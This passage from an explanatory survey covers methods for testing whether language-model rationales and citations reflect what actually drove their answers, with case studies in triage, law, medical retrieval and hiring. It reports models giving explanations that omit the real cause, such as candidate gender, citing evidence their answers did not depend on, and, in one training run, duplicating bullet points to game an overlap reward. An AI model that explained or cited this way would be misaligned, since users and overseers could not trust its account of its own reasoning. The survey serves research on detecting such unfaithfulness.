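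The evaluator also needs a matched control, which is the same edit applied to comparable text that the model did not quote. Deleting any five words makes the note shorter and perhaps odder. "No fever. Came by taxi" has five words, like "spreads to the left arm", so it is a reasonable match for that phrase. The quantity of interest is then a difference between two drops:

specific effect = (drop after removing the quoted text) − (drop after removing the matched text)

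*Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) reports a clear result for questions about images. Covering the part of the image that mattered for the question reduced accuracy from 0.641 to 0.359, while covering an equally large part that didn't matter reduced it only to 0.635.

The control can also cast doubt on an apparent finding. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) tested two programs that predict whether a conference will accept a paper. Removing evidence from a paper and removing neutral text moved both programs' scores in the same direction. On the 93 papers with both edits, removing evidence lowered the scores by only about 0.03 standard deviations more than removing neutral text did, and the intervals for this difference included zero for both programs. Without the neutral edits,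 the researchers could have mistaken the effect of removing text for the effect of removing evidence.

A single control can mislead if it contains what the model relied on. For example, using the age as the control for Model B would give a specific effect of −0.61. That number shows that the model relied on something it didn't quote, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary edit matters. Using several randomly chosen controls is safer.

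### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most removal tests use two scores from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the snippets of text that support each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer on input x, and let r be the selected text, here the two quotations:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

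sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence in its answer drops when the selected text is removed. A high score is good because it suggests that the model relied on that text. Model A scores 0.57 and Model B scores 0.01. A negative score means that the model became more confident after the removal, which would be strange if the selected text were the reason for the answer.

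Sufficiency measures how far the model's probability for its answer falls when only the selected text remains, so a low score is good despite the name. Suppose Model A and Model B both give "urgent" a probability of 0.92 on the full note. With only the two quotations, Model A gives it 0.90 and Model B gives it 0.28, so their sufficiency scores are 0.02 and 0.64. In a note this short, the sufficiency run is also the best available control for removing both phrases, because it deletes the other eight words, almost as many as the nine deleted in the comprehensiveness run.

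A rationale can score well on both measures just by quoting the whole note. Its sufficiency is zero, the perfect score, because nothing is missing when only the quoted text remains. Its comprehensiveness is also likely to be high, because removing the quoted text leaves an empty note. The scores are therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other text of the same length.

DeYoung and colleagues reported such a reference point for a dataset of sentence pairs. They removed the words that different methods had ranked as most important and averaged comprehensiveness over several amounts of removed text. Words chosen by the LIME method scored 0.437. Words chosen by the model's attention weights, which many researchers had read as explanations, scored 0.105, and random words scored 0.081. The attention score is so close to the random score that it gives little evidence that the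 “important” words influenced the model more than random words did.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They draw random sets of words, usually 50, each the same size as the selected set, and report a win rate, the share of random sets that the selected words beat. A rationale that copied the whole text would have a win rate of zero, since every random set of that size would also be the whole text. They also applied raw ERASER-style scores and win rates to steps of written reasoning, in 60 combinations of model and task. For comprehensiveness, the two measures disagreed on pass or fail in 44% of the comparisons. In 92% of these disagreements, the raw score passed and the win rate failed. For Llama-70B on commonsense questions, the raw score was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%, so most random selections did at least as much damage.

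### When either phrase would have been enough

For Model A, removing only the first phrase produces a drop of 0.02, removing only the second produces a drop of 0.03, and removing both produces a drop of 0.57. Either phrase is enough for Model A to answer "urgent", so removing one changes little while the other remains. This is called overdetermination, where two or more sources are each sufficient for the answer. An evaluator who tested the quotations one at a time would wrongly conclude that Model A relied on neither.

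Four of the runs in the table can be combined to detect it:

interaction = P(full note) − P(without first) − P(without second) + P(without both)

For Model A, this is 0.92 − 0.90 − 0.89 + 0.35 = −0.52. A clearly negative value means the phrases can stand in for each other, a value near zero means their effects add up, and a positive value means each phrase needs the other. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a related interaction index by planting invented words in training data, including two that could each trigger the same label. The index recognized redundant words well, scoring 0.901 where 1 is perfect, but the planted data did not support the same conclusion for words that work only in combination.

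Each added quotation doubles the number of combinations of kept and removed text, from four with two quotations to 1,024 with ten. Testing all of them is rarely practical, which is one reason some attribution methods average over a random sample of removals.

In some tasks, we can tell in advance which evidence is redundant. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses puzzles from a linguistics competition, in which solvers work out an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. In a puzzle about Pali, only one sentence contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and deleting that sentence makes two questions unanswerable. In a puzzle about Abawiri, other sentences repeat the information in the deleted one, so a perfect solver would give the same answers without it. An unchanged answer therefore means something different in the two puzzles, even if the solver read every sentence equally carefully.

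Ordinary documents also repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for repeated facts in long reports, slide decks and papers. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions they checked depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the correct source. Among questions on financial reports, it was about half. In one report, the share of voters who had seen more mudslinging than in past elections appears on pages 7 and 34, each time in both a chart and a sentence.

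They then gave four models six pages at a time and covered facts with gray boxes. GPT-6.1 Sol had correctly answered 32 of the questions with repeated facts. It still got 93.8% of these right when the researchers covered only the marked source, but 53.1% when they covered every copy they had found. Across the four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked source was covered but became wrong when all the known copies were. Random masks of the same area changed only 3.7% to 10.1%. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, and in some cases the fact was still visible in a figure or logo, which would make the measured effect too small. An evaluator who covered only the cited chart would often have wrongly concluded that the answer did not depend on the fact in the chart.

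Yuan and colleagues conclude that masking one region shows whether that region was necessary, and masking all copies shows whether the answer depended on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used. The same limit applies to Model A. It would have answered "urgent" without the first phrase, but that phrase may still have contributed when both were present. Similarly, if someone takes two painkillers and either would have stopped the headache, the first may still have helped.

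Removing the two phrases leaves Model B's probability at 0.91, so the phrases were not necessary. Removing the age but keeping the phrases lowers the probability to 0.30, so the phrases were not sufficient either, even with the rest of the note. This second result rules out the possibility that the phrases and the age were each sufficient, which the unchanged answer alone could not do.

The answer can also be too coarse a measure, because deleting evidence can change a model's output probabilities without changing its answer. In *SELD* (2026), researchers deleted a key sentence from a text and, separately, a control sentence. In 63% to 78% of the pairs with readable answers, the answer stayed the same both times. In a later test on such pairs, the drop in the answer's probability pointed to the key sentence in only 53.9% of cases, close to chance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares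 more of the model's output probabilities, did so in 70.3%.

### Inserting a word instead of removing one

Removal starts with the text that a model quoted and tests whether it affected the answer. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead insert a word that changes the answer, then check whether the new explanation mentions that word.

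In their example, a model reads that a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and decides whether this fits the statement "A tall person in a suit". The model answers "neutral", because the man may or may not be tall. When the researchers change the statement to "a blue suit", the model answers "contradiction" but gives the explanation "A man is not a tall person." The explanation fails the test because it leaves out "blue", the word that changed the answer.

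Atanasova and colleagues used a second model to propose insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. The highest rate of such failures ranged from 37% to 59% of test items, depending on the dataset. These figures come from T5-base, a small model by current standards, and partly reflect how good the search for insertions was. The researchers also note that an inserted word might work indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input. They assume this is rare but did not test it.

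Their second test resembles sufficiency but works for free-text explanations. It turns the stated reasons into a new input and checks whether the model gives the same answer. In one case, the explanation for "neutral" was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the model answered that the second follows from the first, not "neutral".

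The insertion test has the same loophole as the ERASER scores. An explanation that repeats the whole input always mentions the inserted word, so it always passes, although it contains no information about which words mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, responded by testing whether explanations mention influential words more often than harmless ones. They also replaced the yes-or-no question of whether the answer changed with the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the insertion:

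TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

A word that moves an answer from 1% to 49% now counts for much more than one that moves it from 49% to 51%, although only the second may change the top answer. In one example, the model must decide whether some horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" produces a distance of 0.7, and the model then explains that the horses are not scrawny because they are joyous. The final score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A model that mentions every inserted word gets no credit, because its mentions don't vary with the words' effects.

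The new score can change which explanations look more faithful. When Llama-2-70B answered first and explained afterwards, it failed the original insertion test on 24.1% of the relevant cases in a set of commonsense questions and on 29.3% in a set of sentence pairs, so its explanations of the commonsense answers looked more faithful. But the correlation was only 0.083 for the commonsense questions, compared with 0.411 for the sentence pairs. The commonsense explanations repeated large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

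*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correlation has a weakness too. Most random insertions don't change the answer; on one dataset, only 1.4% changed Qwen2.5-72B's. When influential words are this rare, the correlation heavily penalizes mentions of words that had no effect, so short explanations score better than long ones from the same model. The paper's alternative is to ask the model for explanations of several lengths and measure how well the mentions separate words that changed the answer from words that didn't. A score of 0.5 means the mentions carry no information, and 1 means they separate the words perfectly. Across 75 models, faithfulness generally rose with task accuracy, both on this score and on the older ones.

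That result is encouraging, but the tasks were ordinary commonsense problems, where an accurate model would gain little by concealing how it decided. The tests also insert only adjectives and adverbs and check whether the same word or word stem appears in the explanation, so they miss synonyms and give credit even when the explanation uses the word illogically. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises the broader question of whether tests of this kind measure faithfulness at all or only how consistent a model's outputs are with one another. Such consistency is useful for predicting how a triage model will treat the next patient, but less useful for learning which internal steps produced the answer.

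### Is an edited input still a fair test?

The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests based on edited inputs are unreliable for language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change a prediction. Unnatural text can trigger a refusal, and artificial text can contain patterns that a model uses. A model may also ignore the input and answer from parametric knowledge, for instance by still predicting a text's sentiment after all its emotional words have been removed.

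The points about noise and commas are correct, and they are a good reason to distrust any test with only one edit and one run. Repeated runs measure the noise, and matched controls measure the effect of the commas. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that evaluations account for both, which is more an argument for improving the test than for abandoning it.

Part of the test's purpose is to detect answers that come from parametric knowledge. If a model gives the same answer without the quoted text, a rationale that credits that text is suspect, and Herrewijnen and colleagues also accept this reading. A run with no evidence makes the result easier to interpret. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) scores one fixed answer with the full context, with no context, and with each passage removed in turn. If a model is as confident without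 any document as with it, the document was not necessary. It may still have contributed, because the document and the model's memory can each be enough to produce an answer, just as two phrases can. False values like those Abbas and colleagues use make the document and the model's memory support different answers.

Refusals belong in a separate column of the results. If Model A replied that it could not assess an incomplete note, the probability of "urgent" would fall without the model moving towards "not urgent". When *From Tool State to Scientific Action* removed titles and abstracts from the retrieved papers but kept their identifiers, all 243 attempts by each of two models under the standard prompt ended in a verdict of not enough information. The models needed the text to reach any other verdict, but a result this uniform can't show which sentence in an abstract they would have relied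 on.

The objection about unnatural text is the hardest to answer, because the alternatives to deletion have problems of their own. Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with infilling, which replaces the unselected words with words from other texts. In their example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", the selected words are "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty one. With the other words deleted, it gives 0.72, so the selected words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. With the other words replaced, it gives 0.61, so they preserve 39%. Switching from deletion to infilling also lowers the win rate against random words from 92% to 68%.

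On real data, the largest gap between the methods was for Llama-3.2 on sentence pairs. The selected words beat 86.4% of the random sets under deletion but 42.6% under infilling, so the explanation would pass with deletion and score worse than chance with infilling. On long film reviews, infilling gave the higher score for most models, perhaps because deleting most of a long review damages it badly. Changing the method moved only 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset across the pass mark. For Qwen on sentence pairs, both methods gave about 77%, and this agreement is much better evidence than either figure alone.

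Deletion and replacement also test different things. Deleting "aged 78" tests how the model answers without an age, while changing it to "aged 38" tests how it answers for a younger patient. Replacing "chest pain since Tuesday" with "no chest pain" adds a reason against urgency, which might change Model B's answer even though deleting the original phrase barely affected it. Replacement with contrary text can therefore make a model seem to rely on the original more than it did.

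A neutral placeholder avoids adding a contrary reason. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which studies models that play survey respondents, compares deleting three of the respondent's attributes with keeping their labels but giving the values as "not recorded". If both changes have the same effect, the loss of information is a better explanation than the shorter prompt. But placeholders can have small effects of their own. When *ChainCheck* (2026) replaced passage titles with neutral ones, its measured contrasts fell by about 0.05 on one dataset and moved in no consistent direction on another.

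Researchers can also make the edits more natural. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model to write coherent insertions for the word-insertion test. Matton and colleagues had a second model write realistic variants of whole questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which studies clinical decisions, instead deletes text directly because the result is simpler to interpret. Text written by a model reads better but may contain the exploitable patterns that Herrewijnen and colleagues warn about.

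The best reply is to use pairs of inputs that are equally natural. In a case from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, GPT-5.2 has to choose between inaction, which kills four men, and action, which kills four women. It chooses inaction, and its stated reason is a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swap the genders, it chooses action. Both versions are natural, so unnatural text can't explain the change. The numbers are still equal after the swap, so the stated principle can't be the full reason for the first answer. The same kind of edit is possible in the triage note, since a patient of 38 is as ordinary as one of 78. Long documents are harder to edit this way, because every other mention of a changed fact has to be kept consistent.

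### One explanation, different verdicts

A careful evaluator still has to choose what to score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the choice can determine which explanation wins. They construct a model with four input features and three explanations of the same output, each naming two features as the most important. Rescaled so that the full input gives the answer a probability of 1.00, their example looks like this:

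| Features named | Probability with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The explanation that names features 2 and 3 ranks first on sufficiency, and the one that names 3 and 4 ranks first on comprehensiveness. A third criterion, infidelity, measures how far an explanation's importance scores are from the changes that follow an edit. Removing one feature at a time produces drops of 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The explanation that names features 1 and 2 predicts these drops exactly, so it ranks first on infidelity, although it ranks last on the other two criteria. The rankings differ even though the numbers contain no measurement error.

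Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ambiguity in the explanations. A list of selected features can mean either that the answer depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. They conclude that an evaluator should choose the criterion that fits how the explanation will be used, and they apply this to the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants.

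Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would remove 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. An applicant whose credit use was recorded incorrectly would have no reason to check it. Testing one factor at a time would reveal these 4-point effects, but it would miss factors that can each trigger the same penalty. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the test shows no effect for either.

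That second case has the same structure as Model A's two phrases. A nurse who suspects that "since Tuesday" is a mistake needs the result of removing that phrase alone, which is a drop of only 0.02. To find out whether the model took the patient's symptoms into account, a doctor needs the result of removing both phrases together, a drop of 0.57. Both numbers are correct, but a report that called the quotations "faithful" or "unfaithful" would be of little use to either reader unless it also stated which question was being answered.

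## Removal studies: evidence quoted or named that the answer did not depend on

Model A and Model B gave clean results because their probabilities are invented, but results from real models have been messier. In the studies below, a model quoted, cited or named some evidence, usually correctly, and researchers then removed or replaced that evidence to see whether the answer changed. They often found little change. The answer may not have depended on the evidence, but the model may also have got the same information some other way, or the correct answer may have stayed the same.

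### A clinical model rewarded for matching the record

Shin and Kim (2026), in *GLoC-EHR*, trained a small language model to make three predictions from hospital records: whether a patient will die in the hospital, stay longer than seven days, or return within 30 days of discharge. The model lists findings from the record as bullet points, writes its reasoning, and then answers yes or no. Shin and Kim first trained it to imitate about 2,500 explanations from a larger model that could see the outcome and wrote each explanation to fit it.

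Shin and Kim then trained it with rewards. It gained one point for a correct answer and lost one for a wrong answer. It also received a smaller reward based on how many of the findings it listed could be matched by a program to entries in the record. The program compares words, giving rare words more weight, and rejects a finding that gets a negation or a direction such as "high" or "low" wrong.

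Even a careful overlap score is easy to exploit. In an early trial that rewarded every matched bullet, responses with ten or more duplicated bullets earned an average reward of 0.63, compared with 0.15 for responses with fewer than three, because repeating one real finding lowered the share of unsupported ones. The final version rewards each finding only once and gives more reward for uncommon findings.

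As intended, this reward lowered the share of listed findings that matched nothing in the record from 0.58 to 0.44. The share stayed at 0.577 in a version trained without the evidence terms. But both versions predicted about equally well, with macro AUROCs of 0.866 and 0.867.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. The AUROC for predicting death is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Macro AUROC is the unweighted average of the AUROCs for the three predictions.

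Shin and Kim tested whether their model's answers depended on the findings it cited. The model receives a record by two routes. The global route compresses the whole record into 64 vectors (lists of numbers), and the local route supplies up to 64 individual entries. In 2,062 cases, the model had cited at least one finding that was among the local entries. Shin and Kim masked the cited entries and had the model write the whole response again. As a matched control, they masked the same number of uncited entries that were about as uncommon as the cited ones.

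| Result after masking | Cited entries masked | Uncited entries masked |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the probability of "yes" | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Answers that changed | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Originally cited findings that the new response cites again | 86.3% | 88.0% |

Macro AUROC was 0.003 lower with the cited entries masked than with the uncited ones masked, with an interval from −0.009 to 0.002. For readmission, Shin and Kim had seen a difference of −0.010 in their first 500 cases. They fixed the test in advance and repeated it on 1,000 new cases, where the difference was +0.002. Masking the cited entries therefore had no detectable effect beyond that of masking uncited ones, but the result for deaths is weak because only 17 of the patients in the test had died.

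The last row of the table suggests why. The model still listed 86.3% of the findings when their entries were masked, almost as many as when the entries were available. A removal test is informative only if it removes the information. Yuan and colleagues, who covered facts in long documents with gray boxes, set a limit before they ran any model. Among facts that appeared in only one place, at most 20% of the answers could survive the mask. The masks used on the clinical model would fail a comparable check.

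The global summary is the most likely reason, because it covers the same events and masking local entries leaves it intact. A version of the model with only the global route reached a macro AUROC of 0.864, so the summary alone was nearly enough for the predictions. The encoder also processes all the events in the record together, so an unmasked entry may contain information from a masked one. Some of the repeated findings could also be guesses, since the model often lists findings that are not in the record.

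Shin and Kim acknowledge that a small effect "can reflect redundant evidence". Their result shows that the answers hardly depended on the local entries for the cited findings, but the answers may still have depended on the findings themselves.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, tested directly for this kind of redundancy. They trained small models to answer questions about videos and to cite a few frames and a box within them for each step of reasoning. They blacked out the cited boxes or, as a control, boxes of the same size elsewhere on the same frames. The cited boxes were usually in the right place, both in artificial videos of colliding objects and in real videos. In the artificial videos, covering the cited boxes overturned 9.7% of the correct answers, compared with 4.5% for the control. In the real videos, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%,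 so the cited boxes seemed not to matter there.

But a citation in the real videos typically pointed to two frames, while the person or object it named was visible in 14 of the 16 frames the model saw. When the researchers covered that person or object in every frame, 10.2% of the correct answers changed. Covering other areas with boxes of the same size changed 5.5%. The answers depended more on the named person or object than on the particular frames cited. An equivalent test of the clinical model would delete the finding from the record before the encoder reads it, removing it from both routes.

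### Legal verdicts after a change of authority

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether models' legal verdicts follow from the authorities they name. They used seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and prompted them to name the authority behind each verdict (a treaty article, precedent, legal category or contract clause). The researchers then changed the authority while keeping the facts of the case the same.

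In their illustration, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. A model first has to decide whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It then gets the same facts but has to decide about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 but probably not of Article 3.

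The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their responses. This shows little, since the prompt required a name and the question supplied it in three of the four datasets. The models were less consistent in changing their verdicts when the authority changed. The table shows the range across models for the main comparison in each dataset.

| Dataset | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed, full sample | Verdicts that changed where the correct verdict must differ |
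|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR (human rights cases) | Convention article | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| SCOTUS (US Supreme Court opinions) | legal category | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| ContractNLI (non-disclosure agreements) | contract clause | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| CaseHOLD (US court decisions) | name of the cited precedent | 0.0–21.7% | none: the correct answer stays the same |

The full-sample figures look worse than they are, because even a perfect model would not score 100%. Each opinion in the SCOTUS data has one main category. Half of the 30 opinions were about criminal procedure, and on those 15 a perfect model would answer "yes" for criminal procedure and "no" for economic activity. On most of the others it might correctly answer "no" both times, so it could change as few as half of its verdicts. The highest figure in the study, 76.7%, came from Llama-3.3-70B, which also answered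 96.7% of the original SCOTUS questions correctly.

The last column is fairer because it includes only cases in which exactly one of the two authorities applies, so a perfect model would change every verdict. None of the models tested this way changed more than 66.7% of its verdicts, so each gave at least one wrong verdict in a third or more of these cases.

A wrong verdict doesn't prove that the model ignored the authority. Suppose a model considers each authority separately and gets 80% of the questions right, with independent errors. Its two verdicts will differ when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The best results on SCOTUS and ContractNLI are close to that. If the model tossed a coin for each verdict, the two would differ 50% of the time, which is about the rate for most of the models on ECHR.

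The lowest figure, 21.4% for Llama-3-8B on ECHR, is the most informative. The model's two verdicts should always have differed, but they agreed far more often than they would have by chance. Something must have pushed both verdicts toward the same answer. It could be the facts, which were the same in both prompts and may sound like a violation of something, or a general tendency to give one of the two answers.

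Sadhu and colleagues also reworded the Article 8 question without changing its meaning, which changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Switching to Article 3 changed 31.0% to 58.6% of the verdicts for the same five models, and every model changed more verdicts after the switch than after the rewording. So the authority had some effect on the verdicts, but much less than the rate of naming it suggests.

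A different baseline replaced the second article with an invented authority. This changed between 10.0% and 51.7% of the ECHR verdicts. For two of the five models, it changed more verdicts than the real article did. These changes are hard to interpret as noise, because nobody can violate an article that does not exist, so a careful model might reasonably change every "violation" to "no violation".

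All these percentages come from small samples, with 30 cases per model in the full samples and 10 to 12 for the ContractNLI figures in the last column. Qwen3-14B's 31.0% on ECHR has a 95% interval from 13.8% to 48.3%, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

The CaseHOLD results need to be interpreted separately. In this task, a model sees an excerpt from a court decision with the holding (the legal rule the court takes from a cited case) blanked out, and picks the missing holding from five options. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else, which they could do in 24 of the 30 excerpts.

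An unchanged answer may well be correct here, because the excerpt still describes the dispute and the court's argument, and the same holding still fits the gap. A human lawyer could also solve most of these questions with the case name blacked out. A model that switched to a different holding because of the name "Doe v. Roe" would be more worrying. Low sensitivity to the case name shows that the name was not necessary, but not that the model ignored the law in the excerpt.

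The 0.0% in the table is also imprecise, because it comes from only 18 usable answers by Qwen3-8B, none of which changed. A model that changes 15% of its answers on average would still show no change in 18 answers about one time in twenty.

### Replacing everything the model retrieved

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, replaced all the evidence at once, whereas the swaps above changed one authority at a time. Given a medical exam question, their model searches clinical guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical facts. It then writes a summary of the evidence with numbered citations, followed by an answer.

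Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model. The first was trained only to imitate examples from stronger models. The second was then also rewarded for correct answers, whatever it cited. The full version received credit for a correct answer only if every claim in its summary cited a passage that supported it, as judged by a separate program. In the test, the researchers replaced all retrieved passages with either passages for other questions or a notice that the search had found nothing.

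| Training | Accuracy with the right passages | With passages for other questions | With no passages | Claims without a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% | 16.5% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% | 31.8% |
| Rewarded for correct answers with supported claims | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% | 4.7% |

With irrelevant passages, the model trained only on correct answers scored 5.18 points lower, and the full version scored 16.62 points lower. The two were almost equally accurate with the right passages, so an accuracy benchmark would hardly distinguish them. The model trained only on correct answers could evidently answer most of the questions from knowledge stored in its parameters, and its training did not discourage this. It also had the highest share of claims without a supporting citation, nearly twice that of the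 version it started from.

The drops appear to compare accuracy on two different sets of questions, so their exact size may be unreliable. Chen and colleagues describe the test as covering 800 questions, but 74.56% is not a possible score on 800 questions, and all three figures in the first column are identical to the averages for the full test sets, which contain about 7,000 questions. The contrast between the models is less affected, because both answered the same 800 questions with irrelevant passages. On those questions, the model trained only on correct answers scored 10.88 points higher.

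The test also has no matched control, such as the same passages in a different order, so some of each drop may be a reaction to any change. Distraction by irrelevant text can't be the main explanation, because every version did even worse with no passages. Caution may explain part of the larger drop, since the prompt includes an instruction to say when the evidence is insufficient, and the full version's training penalized unsupported claims. Such a model might hold back an answer it could have given from memory.

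Even the full version got 54.63% right without any passages. Most of these questions have four options, so this is well above chance, and parametric knowledge was probably enough for many of its correct answers too. The passages could also have been enough on their own for those answers. Because the researchers replaced all the passages together, the result can't show whether the cited ones mattered more than the uncited ones.

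One of the paper's examples shows how a model can mix the two sources. The question concerns a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes and an earlier heart attack. The model trained only on correct answers found and cited a guideline that recommends metformin plus a drug with a proven heart benefit, and it answered correctly. It then added, without a citation, that the drug empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The full version looked up the trial and reported the 38% correctly.

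One result in the study favors overlap, because the models that copied more also depended more on what they had retrieved. Chen and colleagues measured copying by comparing each model's sentences with the evidence that best supported them, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The model trained only on correct answers scored 0.26, the imitation model 0.31 and the full version 0.34. The result fits the finding by Long and colleagues that training a model to copy makes it follow the context more often. But it compares only three averages, and the gaps between them are too small to help much with a single answer.

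Chen and colleagues' reward requires the cited text to support the claims, but they state that it can't ensure that the text causally influences the decision. The removal test suggests that dependence on the text increased anyway, perhaps because looking things up is the easiest way to produce claims that a retrieved passage supports.

### One question with a perfect citation score

Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed documents one at a time in *ProvenAI*, which is closer to a test of individual citations. Their worked example asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. A three-billion-parameter model received ten documents and correctly answered that both were American. It cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as the source, which gave it a perfect citation score of 1.0.

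Faizan and Alharthi then removed each document, generated a new answer and measured the difference:

influence = 0.8 × (1 − shared words / all words) + 0.2 × (1 − shared citations / all citations)

"All words" means the distinct words in either version of the answer, and citations are counted the same way. By this measure, one of the two cited documents counted as "used" and the other as a "hallucinated citation". Seven of the eight uncited documents counted as influential.

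These labels are much less reliable than they sound, because the formula measures changes in wording rather than meaning. If "Yes, both were American" became "Both men were American, so yes", with the same citations, the influence would be 0.8 × (1 − 4/6), or 0.27, although the answer is the same. Greedy decoding, where a model always picks the most likely next word, removes randomness between identical runs, but any change to the prompt can still change the wording.

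The cutoff for "influential" is also relative. It is normally the median of the ten scores for that question, so about half the documents count as influential whatever they contain. In this example, the average score was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. Together, the ten scores fell short of 1 by only about 0.3, so no document can have scored below about 0.65. Removing the "hallucinated" citation must therefore have changed more than half of the words, and it got that label only because removing most of the other documents changed even more.

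The average also implies that the citations changed almost completely from run to run, because the citation part of the formula would have to average more than 0.8 even if every word of every answer had changed. Yet both relevant documents were still present in eight of the ten runs. Unstable model output, or a program that failed to read the model's citations, seems a more likely explanation than seven documents each shaping the answer. A control run that reordered the documents without removing any would have helped distinguish these explanations.

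The case illustrates that a citation score and a removal test measure different things, since the score only compares the cited titles with a list. But the case is only one question, and Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal step when they ran the full set of 7,405 validation questions. The formula also does not include whether the answer changed from "yes" to "no".

### Comparing stated influences with measured ones

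All the tests so far start from what a model cited. Matton, Ness and colleagues (*Walk the Talk?*, 2025) start from everything in the question and check whether the parts that affect the answer are the parts the explanations mention.

In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A is a 54-year-old man who is intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B is a 26-year-old woman who likes helping people and solves problems well. Across 100 responses, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose Candidate A, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. In both versions, the explanations often mentioned the candidates' skills and ages but never their gender.

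Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes versions in which one concept is different or missing. The causal effect of a concept is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the edited and the original question:

effect = Σ P(answer | edited) × ln [P(answer | edited) / P(answer | original)]

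The effect is zero if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the gender swap, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across the concepts in a question. A score of 1 means the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects.

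On 30 questions from a medical licensing exam, with 50 responses to each version, the average faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), 0.34 for GPT-4o (0.05 to 0.65) and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.01 to 0.59). The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the three models could easily be wrong. All three models are at least two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

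One question describes a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice, shows signs of anorexia and refuses treatment. The model has to choose a long-term therapy. *Walk the Talk?* reports these figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Concept | Measured effect of removing it | Share of explanations that mention it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
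| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

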